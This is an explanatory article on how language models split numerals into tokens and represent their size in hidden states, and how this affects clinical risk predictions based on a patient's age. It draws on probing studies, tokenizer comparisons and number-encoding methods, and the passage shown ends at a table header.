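# How language models handle numbers in text, and what this does to risk predictions based on age

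## How an age in a patient's notes becomes a risk estimate

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, which enables them to answer questions, summarise documents and sort them into categories. Medical researchers use them to estimate risks from doctors' and nurses' notes, such as the chance that a patient will die in hospital or within 90 days of going home. Age is a common risk factor for such outcomes, and a note often states it in the first line.

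A conventional risk formula receives the age as a number. A language model receives it as characters in a text, among many other characters. Take an invented note:

> 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and hypertension, three days of cough and fever. Temperature 38.4 °C, heart rate 104, blood pressure 118/70 mmHg, oxygen saturation 92%. Weight 70 kg, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL.

People use "number" for several things that need separate names here. A numeral is the written form, such as the characters "74". A number is the value that the numeral stands for. A quantity is a value with its unit and meaning, here 74 years of age. The note contains the numeral "70" twice, once for the lower blood pressure reading and once for the weight, so the same number expresses two unrelated quantities.

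### From characters to an output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, explains that a language model's software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A numeral may be one token or several, depending on the model. Each token has an index, its place in the model's vocabulary list. The index of "74" might be 5,120 or 31,007, a label unrelated to the value 74.

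The model then replaces each index with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers learned in training. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list for every token. The updated list is the token's hidden state at that layer. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to an earlier draft of the same book (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

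Information moves between tokens through a step called attention. In simplified form, the model computes a new list for token *i* as a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, for all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the list for token *j* from the layer below, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that token *j* receives in the sum for token *i*. For each token *i*, the weights add up to 1, and the model computes them from how well the lists for tokens *i* and *j* match. Real models run many such sums in parallel, each with its own learned settings. At the token "old", a large weight on "74" would carry the age into the hidden state of "old", and further layers can carry it to the end of the text. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one, so the age can change the answer only if some information about it reaches that hidden state.

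After the final layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end of the response.

Because of this loop, a direct answer works differently from a reasoning mode. Suppose a doctor asks for the patient's mean arterial pressure, which is the lower blood pressure reading plus a third of the difference between the two readings. In a direct answer, the model produces "86" at once, so it has to do the whole calculation inside its layers. In a reasoning mode, it first writes the steps: 118 − 70 = 48, 48 ÷ 3 = 16, 70 + 16 = 86. Each written result becomes part of the text, and attention can draw on it when the model produces later tokens.

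### Three routes from a note to a risk

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model that researchers have trained further on labelled cases, so that it outputs the probability of one outcome. van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, built such classifiers from 48,745 admission notes in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They started from BioBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical articles, added a training stage that linked symptoms to outcomes, and then fine-tuned it on tasks that included death in hospital, which occurred in about 10% of cases. A classifier of this type usually ends in a simple formula:

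p = σ(a · h + b)

The hidden state h represents the note, a and b are learned parameters, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The age enters the model as a numeral in the note's text, not through a separate input field. Its effect on p depends on what the model learned from the labelled cases and from pretraining.

A model's length limit can determine whether the patient's age reaches it. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), which introduces a method for fine-tuning on discharge notes, uses one model that accepts up to 512 tokens and another that accepts up to 4,096. Cutting off the end of a longer note to fit the limit keeps an age in the first line but may remove one that appears only in a later section.

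Zero-shot prediction needs no labelled cases. The user gives a general-purpose model the note and a question, and takes the risk from the response. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, did this with the discharge summaries of cancer patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Their prompt offered two answer words, POSITIVE for a patient expected to live longer than 90 days after discharge and NEGATIVE for any other. They switched the reasoning mode off and began the reply for the model with the words "The correct answer is", so that an answer word had to follow. The risk score was the share of probability that fell on the word for death:

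score = P(NEGATIVE) / (P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE))

If the model gave NEGATIVE a probability of 0.24 and POSITIVE 0.56, the score would be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.30. Zhan and colleagues caution against reading this as a 30% risk of death. The score is computed from the last hidden state with a formula much like the classifier's, but the model learned the weights by predicting words, and nobody has fitted them to recorded deaths. Any effect of the numeral "74" therefore reflects what the model learned about age and death from its general training.

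*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) tests zero-shot survival estimates from leading general-purpose models, without fine-tuning. When the source is a database instead of a note, researchers first convert the record to text, as *MedJev* (2026) describes for medical prediction. The conversion program then determines how the age is worded, such as "age: 74" or "The patient is 74 years old".

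The remaining route uses a clinical risk score, a published formula or points table that turns patient data into a risk or a risk category. The model extracts the inputs from the note, and then either the model or an ordinary program applies the score. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) uses an agent, a model that can call other programs, to search for the right calculator based on what the calculator assesses, which patients it is for and which inputs it needs. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a language model extracts the facts and fixed rules make the decision. The age is a numeral in the note's text and has to be converted to a number, 74, before the score can be applied. A reader can check that number, but can't do this with a classifier or a zero-shot score, where the age stays mixed into the hidden states.

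### The age that reaches the model

Clinicians write the same age in many ways. *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018) used a search pattern for ages that covered "year old", "year-old", "yo" and "y.o.", even though its notes came from a single database.

Privacy rules change the age further before researchers see it. MIMIC-III replaces every age above 89 with the label "Age over 90". *SHIELD* (2026), a newer collection of clinical notes, keeps ages as written but changes those above 89 to 89, following the Safe Harbor standard of the US health privacy law HIPAA, so an "89" in those notes may belong to a patient of 89 or of 97. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the MIMIC-IV notes, describes a stricter treatment in which three underscores replace each identifying item.

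If de-identification removes the patient's age as identifying information, the summary opens with a blank followed by "year old man". A model that works from such a summary alone can use age only by inferring it from other clues. To study the effect of age with such notes, researchers have to put the number back in from the database's structured tables.

### What a sensible response to age looks like

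For most adult outcomes, especially death, risk should rise smoothly with age. Suppose the patient in the note has a 10.0% risk of dying at 74, and each additional year multiplies the risk by 1.08. Sensible estimates for the same note would then be 9.3% at 73, 10.8% at 75 and 11.7% at 76. These invented figures show the expected pattern of small increases from each year to the next, with no jump at any particular birthday. A response that always moves in one direction is called monotone. Researchers can check for this with an age sweep, in which they change only the stated age, year by year, and record the predicted risk.

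It is harder to specify how steep the curve should be. Van Aken and colleagues wanted their models to learn the influence of age without overestimating it. A nearly flat curve would ignore a real risk factor, and too steep a curve would let age outweigh the fever and the low oxygen reading. The assumption that risk never falls with age is also only a rule of thumb. Newborns have a higher risk of death than older children, and the pattern may differ again within a particular group of hospital patients.

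Points-based scores, by contrast, are designed to jump at certain ages, so a smooth rise would be an error. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which doctors use to judge stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, gives no points for age below 65, one point from 65 to 74 and two points from 75. The patient in the note has one point for age and one for hypertension, for a total of 2. The total becomes 3 on the patient's 75th birthday, and later birthdays don't change it.

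Formulas can also use age directly, and the result can fall as age rises. The Cockcroft–Gault equation estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, and for a man it is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). The patient's value is 58.3 mL per minute at 74 and 57.4 at 75. Changing the age in the note from 74 to 75 should therefore slightly raise the estimated risk of death, add a whole point to the stroke score and slightly lower the kidney estimate.

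### Judging a risk estimate

Studies of risk prediction usually report the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who did not, with ties counted as half. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three survivors had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient who died has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Zhan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.858 across 11 types of cancer, using the patient's note alone and their better-worded prompt.

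The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example would leave it at 0.83, although every patient's predicted risk would be halved. Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 50 patients a risk of 20%, about 10 should have the outcome. If only five do, the predicted risk is twice the observed rate, however well the model ranks the patients.

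A model could correctly rank older patients above younger ones and still state risks that are far too high for both groups. *MedJev* treats ranking and calibration separately and notes that calibration needs particular care when the outcome is more or less common in the local population than in the data the model learned from. Most work on clinical language models has concentrated on ranking, according to *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction from clinical text.

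### Numbers in clinical text, and four things to do with them

Age is one of many numbers in a patient's record, along with measurements with units, dates and times, percentages, paired readings such as 118/70, and ratings such as a pain level. Some digits, like the 2 in "type 2 diabetes", do not measure anything. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mahendra and colleagues (2024), who identified the common types of numerical information in clinical documents and found numbers in most documents in widely used clinical datasets.

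In *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018), Spithourakis and Riedel found that numerals made up only 4.3% of each sentence on average in records from the London Chest Hospital, but more than 40% of the distinct vocabulary. Their share of the vocabulary is so much larger because many numerals appear rarely, while ordinary words are repeated often.

A model needs several abilities to use a number properly, and each can fail separately. One is finding the right number, since the note about the 74-year-old contains nine numerals and only one is the age.

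Representing the size of an age means treating 74 as close to 75 and far from 24, even though "74" and "24" share a digit. Researchers often describe size by log-magnitude, the logarithm of a number, which puts equal ratios at equal distances, so 40 is as far from 80 as 1 is from 2. To find out whether a model's hidden states record size, they train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from those states. For example, a researcher could run a model on a thousand sentences with different ages, save the hidden state at each age and fit a linear formula that predicts the age from it. If the formula also works on new sentences, the hidden states contain the age in an accessible form. The Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on such methods warns that this does not prove that the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

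A model may also need to compare numbers. The stroke score requires checking whether 74 is at least 75, and a fever rule might depend on whether 38.4 exceeds 38. Calculating means producing a new number from those in the text, such as 140 − 74 = 66 in the kidney formula.

Nguyen and colleagues use a similar division in their benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It covers retrieval, comparison and arithmetic, and adds aggregation, such as counting how many of a patient's heart rate readings were above a limit. Aggregation combines the other skills, since the model has to find every reading, compare each one with the limit and count those above it.

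## How numerals are split into tokens

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. Developers fix its vocabulary and rules before they train the model, so they have already determined how it splits "74" before the model learns anything about age. For numerals, most current models use WordPiece, give each digit its own token, or group up to three digits into one token.

### The main schemes

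BERT, a 2018 Google model on which many clinical classifiers are built, splits text into tokens with a scheme called WordPiece. The WordPiece vocabulary is built from a large text collection and has entries for frequent strings. For any other string, the tokenizer finds the longest entry that matches the beginning, cuts it off and repeats the search on the rest. In the documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library for language models, "puppeteer" becomes "puppet" and "eer". Numerals go through the same procedure. *FiNER* (2022), a study of figures in financial reports, shows BERT splitting 12.78 into three tokens (12, the point and 78) and 9,323.0 into five.

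BERT's vocabulary reflects books and Wikipedia, not hospital notes. Models fine-tuned on clinical notes usually keep this vocabulary because replacing it would mean repeating the pretraining, as *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) points out. Whether these models split a numeral into several tokens therefore depends on how common it was in general text.

Early GPT models had the same irregularity. They used byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of 710, which may get its own token while 711 does not. Developers have since added fixed rules for numerals. Some tokenizers make every digit a token. Others split a numeral into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits at the end.

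| Scheme | 74 | 104 | 7.4 | 1250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | probably 74 | probably 104 | 7 · . · 4 | 1250 or pieces, depending on the vocabulary |
| One token per digit | 7 · 4 | 1 · 0 · 4 | 7 · . · 4 | 1 · 2 · 5 · 0 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 74 | 104 | 7 · . · 4 | 125 · 0 |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 74 | 104 | 7 · . · 4 | 1 · 250 |

The three-digit rule is the more common one among widely used models with public tokenizers. *tiktoken 3.5.1* on docs.rs, a third-party version of OpenAI's tokenizer software, applies it to OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, Llama 3, and DeepSeek V3 and R1. The rule also applies to the GPT-5 series, which uses the same encoding as GPT-4o according to the table in *tiktoken-rs 0.12.0*, a similar package on docs.rs.

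Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and the first two Llama generations use one token per digit. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) places Gemma 2 and Mistral in the same group, although the *tiktoken 3.5.1* code gives Mistral's Tekken tokenizer the three-digit rule. Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer of its Claude 3 models, according to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024). *From Digits to Decisions*, Hugging Face's comparison of tokenizers, mentions a rumour that Claude groups digits from the right.

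### What a model has to learn about 74 and 75

Under the three-digit rule, 74 and 75 are separate vocabulary entries, each with its own embedding. Developers normally fill the embeddings with random numbers before training, so at that point the embedding for 74 is no more similar to the one for 75 than to the one for 12 or "fever".

Training can teach the model the order of numbers like 74 and 75, because they turn up in similar sentences. The training signal, however, treats numerals as unordered categories. For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the text continues with 74 and the model gave 74 a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whether the other 0.8 went to 75 or to 12. One remedy is Number Token Loss, which *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026)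 describes as a regression-like penalty. It treats numerals as points on a scale, so near misses get a smaller penalty.

A model has few examples from which to learn a rare numeral. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) ask how often 153 would have to occur in the training text before a model could tell it from 154. Adult ages probably occur more often than most numerals, since phrases like "74-year-old" are common in both news stories and medical writing.

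When a tokenizer splits numerals into single digits, 74 and 75 share the token 7, so whatever the model learns about a leading 7 applies to both. 74 also shares the token 4 with 24, but that token gives little information about age. The model has to work out from the order of the tokens that the 7 is worth 70 in "74", 700 in "704" and 7 in "7.4". Attention in a text-generating model uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the 7 cannot distinguish a 74-year-old from a 7-year-old. The full age is available only once the numeral has ended. A one-year increase also changes more tokens at some ages than at others. Going from 74 to 75 replaces one digit, going from 79 to 80 replaces both, and going from 99 to 100 replaces both and adds a third.

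When a numeral is split into groups of three digits, the value of each group depends on how many digits follow it. The token 125 stands for 125 in "125", 1,250 in "1250" and 125,000 in "125000". *IGC* (2025), which attaches a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, notes that finding a digit's place value therefore requires knowing the length of the whole numeral.

### Evidence that splitting causes errors

In 2024 Singh and Strouse tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from March 2023. They gave the models 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Without commas, the tokenizer grouped the digits from the left. Commas forced it to group them from the right:

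- from the left: 830·208·0 + 352·945·6 = 118·315·36
- from the right: 8·302·080 + 3·529·456 = 11·831·536

In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, the digits are grouped in threes from the right, so each group in the answer is the sum of the two matching groups (080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, 8 + 3 = 11). If the digits are grouped from the left, the groups in the answer do not line up with those in the numbers being added. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4 when the numbers were written with commas.

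A # or a $ in the same places worked about as well as commas, so the commas probably didn't help merely because people usually write long numbers that way. The extra tokens, which give the model more computing steps, don't seem to explain the improvement either, because separators that kept the digits grouped from the left added just as many tokens and didn't help.

When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers added, GPT-3.5 correctly solved 8.25% of the problems written without commas. In almost all the others, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the answer's second token, was wrong. The model could avoid most of these errors by first rewriting the problem with commas. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model.

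Comparisons between finished models mix the tokenizer's effect with differences in size and training data. *Number Cookbook* (2024) avoided this by training models of 0.9 billion parameters with one-, two- and three-digit tokenizers. The one-digit version was the most accurate on integer addition, decimal addition and integer multiplication. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and scored them on simple arithmetic:

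| Digits in the problem | Plain BPE | Three digits, from the left | Three digits, from the right | One token per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Splitting numerals into single digits has a large advantage for numerals of three or more digits but almost none for two-digit numerals, which include most adult ages. The direction of grouping matters even less for ages, because a numeral of up to three digits stays whole whether digits are grouped in threes from the left or the right. Direction can matter for a white cell count typed as 12500, which becomes 125·00 from the left and 12·500 from the right.

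Leading models now solve addition almost perfectly, according to tests by Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. But Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues found in *1,729 vs. 1729* that accuracy still drops substantially when the same calculation is written in a script or format that is rare in training text.

Baeumel and colleagues later tested whether the way numerals are split affects accuracy mainly when a model reads them or when it writes them. They trained very small models on three-digit addition and varied the input and output formats separately. Models that read and wrote single digits reached 100% accuracy, while models that read and wrote whole numbers reached 85.3%. Models that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, and models that read whole numbers and wrote digits reached 98.6%. Baeumel and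 colleagues conclude that the output format drives the difference. The training curves support this conclusion, but the final accuracies support it only partly, since using single digits for either input or output removed most of the errors.

If they are right, the effect on age-based prediction should be small in many settings, because a fine-tuned classifier reads the age but writes no numeral, and a zero-shot score like that of Zhan and colleagues comes from an answer word. How a model writes numerals would matter where it states a risk such as "23%" or calculates a score.

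Their survey of 120 papers on numerical reasoning also gives a reason to be cautious about rankings. Only 11 papers mentioned how the tested models split numerals, and 83 compared models that split them differently without noting the difference.

A tokenization scheme can improve arithmetic without making the language model better overall. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a 2026 conference paper, compared standard BPE with controlled digit grouping, special number encodings and models that read raw bytes. None of the three alternatives offered a better trade-off than BPE between arithmetic and general language ability.

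### Feeding the value in directly

Another approach computes a number's embedding from its value instead of its digits. In xVal, all numbers share one token, and the model multiplies that token's embedding by the number. The embeddings for 74 and 75 are therefore close together from the start of training, and the model doesn't have to learn their order from text.

xVal loses precision because it has to squeeze all its inputs into the range from −5 to 5. It needs this limit because transformers regularly rescale their hidden states, which interferes with information held in the length of a vector. If one linear scale has to cover platelet counts of up to 250,000, an age of 74 becomes 0.00148 and an age of 75 becomes 0.00150. Kreitner and colleagues used a logarithmic scale in their own test to cover a wide range of numbers, but xVal still did poorly on every task.

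FoNE, another single-token encoding, uses sines and cosines to represent a number as positions on a set of dials. On a dial that completes a turn every 100, the age 74 sits at 0.74 of a turn and 75 at 0.75. On a dial that completes a turn every 10, they sit at 0.4 and 0.5. This keeps the exact digits and makes addition easy, since adding two numbers means adding their turns. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut, so a network has to decode the digits, multiply them and encode the result again.

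Kreitner and colleagues' own method, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which computers commonly store decimal numbers: one for the sign, 11 for the power of two and 52 for the remaining binary digits. Each bit becomes one entry in the embedding, set to −1 or 1. The method appends the bits of the reciprocal, which helps with division, and adds the result to a shared number embedding. The first 64 entries for 74 differ in only one place from those for 75, and also in only one place from those for 90, so a model still has to learn the value of each bit. They acknowledge that the encoding does not vary smoothly with the number's value.

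In small models trained from scratch on comparison, arithmetic and ordinary text, BitTokens came close to perfect on comparisons and single-step calculations, ahead of xVal, FoNE and both digit-based schemes. The digit-based schemes did better at calculating averages, probably because writing an answer digit by digit lets the model work in several steps. Nobody has yet shown the same results in a large model. The software would also have to recognise numbers reliably in running text, which is hard in clinical notes because the 2 in "type 2 diabetes" would receive a value as if it were a measurement.

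Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary tokens and add an extra one before each numeral, with an embedding computed from the numeral's value, so the model receives both the digits and the value. The method outperformed standard models on arithmetic with numbers of up to seven digits. When the model generates a number, the extra token comes before the digits are written, so the model has to estimate that token from its hidden state. Training the model to do this doubles the computation needed for training.

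Most of these changes must be made before pretraining. Ni (2026) finds in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that methods that help models trained from scratch often cannot be applied to existing ones. Regrouping digits is a partial exception. When Hugging Face switched an already trained Llama 3 8B model to grouping digits from the right, its average accuracy in addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791, but switching it to single digits made it fail after a few digits.

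### Value bins in models of coded health records

Some medical models train on coded health records instead of sentences. These records are sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. A common way to give such a model a number is to divide the scale into ranges, called bins, and use one token per bin. With ten-year bins, ages 55 to 64 might share one token and ages 65 to 74 another.

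Bins make learning easier, because each token pools the records of many patients and there are no digits to interpret. They discard every difference inside a bin and create a jump at each boundary. On the invented risk curve from earlier, which rises by 8% a year, the true risk is 4.6% at 64 and 5.0% at 65. If patients are spread evenly over the ages, the average risk is 3.4% in the younger bin and 7.2% in the older one. A model that has only the bin can do no better than these averages:

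| Age | True risk | Best estimate from the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| 65 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| 74 | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The estimate doubles on the patient's 65th birthday, then stays flat for ten years while the true risk doubles. Narrower bins shrink the jumps, but each bin then holds fewer patients. With one bin per year, 74 and 75 are again unrelated tokens, and the model has to learn their order. For the stroke score CHA₂DS₂-VASc, these boundaries would lose no information the score needs, because it changes with age only at 65 and 75.

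## What a model's hidden states record about the size of a number

After the tokenizer splits a numeral, the model turns the tokens into hidden states, which researchers have mostly studied with linear probes. The results suggest that hidden states contain a number's approximate size and often its exact digits. There is less evidence on whether models use that information when they answer.

### How a linear probe works

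A linear probe predicts a number from a hidden state with one weighted sum:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. If a hidden state had only two entries, 2.0 and −1.0, and the probe had weights 30 and −10 with b = 4, the prediction would be 60 + 10 + 4 = 74.

To train the probe, a researcher takes the hidden state at the last token of each numeral, because the model has processed the whole numeral by then. The researcher then chooses w and b to minimize the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. This does not change the language model.

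The test has to use numerals that played no part in the fitting, because real hidden states have thousands of entries. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted probes with 4,096 weights to just 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer. With that many weights a probe can match almost any 26 values, so the perfect fit gave no information about which layer held the size of a number. Researchers reduce this problem with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

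Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ‖w‖²

A larger λ forces smaller weights. Many studies also predict a number's logarithm instead of the number itself. On a base-2 scale, an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of two, whether the true number is 7 or 70,000.

### Early probes of word embeddings

Wallace, Wang and colleagues applied this method to BERT and other models of the time in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019). They took all the whole numbers in a range, shuffled them, trained the probe on 80% and tested it on the other 20%. Their main probe was a small three-layer network, and they also tried a linear one.

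For numbers from 0 to 99, the probe's typical error (the root mean square) was 3.2 with BERT and 2.2 with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding. With random vectors instead of embeddings, the error was 29.9, about the same as always guessing the middle of the range. The embeddings therefore contained information about size, although nobody had trained these models to represent it.

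The probe's error on BERT grew to 29 for numbers up to 999 and to 432 for numbers up to 9,999. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the cause was how BERT splits numerals, since it can break two numbers of similar size into quite different pieces. After training on numbers from −500 to 500, the probe gave almost every larger number a value near the top of that range.

Most ages fall in the range where the probes worked best. A good probe result shows that information about a number's value survived in the hidden states, but it does not show that the language model learned anything about size. In one control, a small untrained network that read the numeral character by character gave an error of 2.6 for numbers from 0 to 99, lower than BERT's. The characters "74" already determine the value, so a probe can recover it from any network that passes the characters on in a usable form.

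### Probes against direct answers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The synthetic dataset had 11,200 number pairs, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits. Each pair had one numeral in scientific notation and one in ordinary notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for the final test.

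For the second dataset, the researchers ran whole scientific papers through the models and saved the hidden states at 5,000 numerals, using 4,000 of them for training. For both datasets, they fitted a separate ridge probe at every layer to predict the base-2 logarithm of the number. They kept the probe from the layer that did best on the validation data and measured its error on the test data.

For Mistral 7B, the probe's median relative error was about 2.3% on the synthetic pairs and 19.06% on the scientific papers. At age 74, an error of 2.3% is about 1.7 years. An error of 19.06% is about 14 years, which would put the age at 88. An equally large error in the other direction would put it at 62, because the probe works with ratios. Half of the errors were larger than these medians.

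These conversions only put the errors on a familiar scale, because Yuchi and colleagues did not probe ages. The pattern they used to find numbers in papers matched only numerals with a decimal point or in scientific notation, so it would have skipped a plain "74". Numbers in papers also span a much wider range than ages and play many roles, from measurements to statistical results. A probe fitted only to ages could well have an error below 19%.

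The 2.3% figure is hard to apply to clinical notes because it holds for one fixed question format. Even within the synthetic data, a probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variation in numbers written in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% of the variation in decimals.

They also trained a yes-or-no probe at the last token of the question to predict which of the two numbers was larger. It was right for 93.5% to 98.9% of the test pairs, depending on the model. When the same models gave a direct answer in words after seeing one solved example, they were right 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. All figures in the table are percentages of correct comparisons:

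| Model | Direct answer | Probe | Direct answer after fine-tuning | Direct answer after fine-tuning with a probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
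| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but they are not directly comparable, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the models saw only one example before answering directly. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently because the correct answer in the example came second. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched to the first position. These models were copying a pattern from the example rather than failing to compare sizes. More examples helped all the models, although the small ones still did no better than chance on numbers within about 7% of each other.

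Ordinary fine-tuning on the training pairs closed most of the gap and raised the average from 57.3% to 91.6%. Yuchi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with an added term in the training objective:

total loss = language loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The added term rewards the model for producing hidden states from which a linear probe can read the correct comparison. Average accuracy rose by another 3.22 percentage points, to 94.8%, removing more than a third of the remaining errors. Mistral and the two Qwen-based models improved most, while Llama 3.1 got slightly worse.

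The difficulty is also narrower than it appears from the first column. Yuchi and colleagues found that models compare two numerals in the same notation without error, and mixed notation is rare for ages. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 94.2% on the mixed pairs.

Probes can also predict numbers that a model has not yet written. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes probes on models that continue a series of numbers. Using only the hidden states, the probes predicted the order of magnitude of the next number with more than 90% accuracy. They also gave finer estimates of its value.

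### Three accounts of the code

Researchers disagree about how hidden states represent a number. Some propose that numbers lie along a line, spaced by the logarithm of their magnitude. The probes of Yuchi and colleagues fit this view, since a single weighted sum of a hidden state's values predicts that logarithm.

Cacioli tested for a logarithmic code without fitting a probe. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 70 is a quantity" and measured the distances between the hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, differences in log-magnitude explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance at the best layers, and plain differences explained 14% to 32%. The logarithm also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models at every layer he examined in the main analysis. A possible cause is that small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, as Cacioli found when he counted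 six million whole numbers in web pages. He did not train models on altered text to see whether the code would change.

If hidden states followed only this code, old ages would be closer together than young ones. The ratio of 25 to 24 is 1.042 and the ratio of 75 to 74 is 1.014, so a year at 74 would move the hidden state about a third as far as a year at 24. A model could still predict that risk rises steeply in old age, but it would have to be more sensitive to small changes in the hidden state at those ages.

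Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that language models represent each digit of a number separately. They started from the errors that models make. When the correct answer to a sum was 833, Llama 3 8B was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model handled the sum as one approximate size, errors close to 833 should have been the most common.

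Their probes place each digit on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with ten positions:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

For the number 74, the tens digit is seven tenths of the way around its circle and the units digit is four tenths of the way around its own. These circles resemble the dials of FoNE, but they came from ordinary training rather than design. Levy and Geva trained probes on 1,800 whole numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that put the whole value on one large circle was right for fewer than 1%. The two models split numerals differently, so the digit code doesn't simply reflect the tokenizer.

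Researchers also changed the digits in the model's hidden states. In the prompt "375+0=", for example, they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of the circle that represents it, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama then wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. Replacing the token with a random number would hit the target 0.1% of the time. The digit code therefore influences the answer, but it is probably not the only thing that does.

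The remaining account is that models represent how a numeral is written as well as its size. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with log distance and with edit distance, the number of characters one has to change, add or delete to turn one numeral into the other. Log distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%.

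Edit distance alone explained 31% when the prompt presented the numerals as strings of characters, with the programming label str(), and still explained 16% when it presented them as integers, with int(). Marjieh and colleagues also asked a model to pick the closest available concentration of a compound. For a target of 331, the options might be 357, which is closer in value, and 231, which differs by one digit. The model sometimes chose wrongly because the other numeral looked more like the target.

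The three accounts make different predictions about which ages a model treats as similar:

| Change in age | Log distance (natural log) | Steps on the digit circles | Edit distance |
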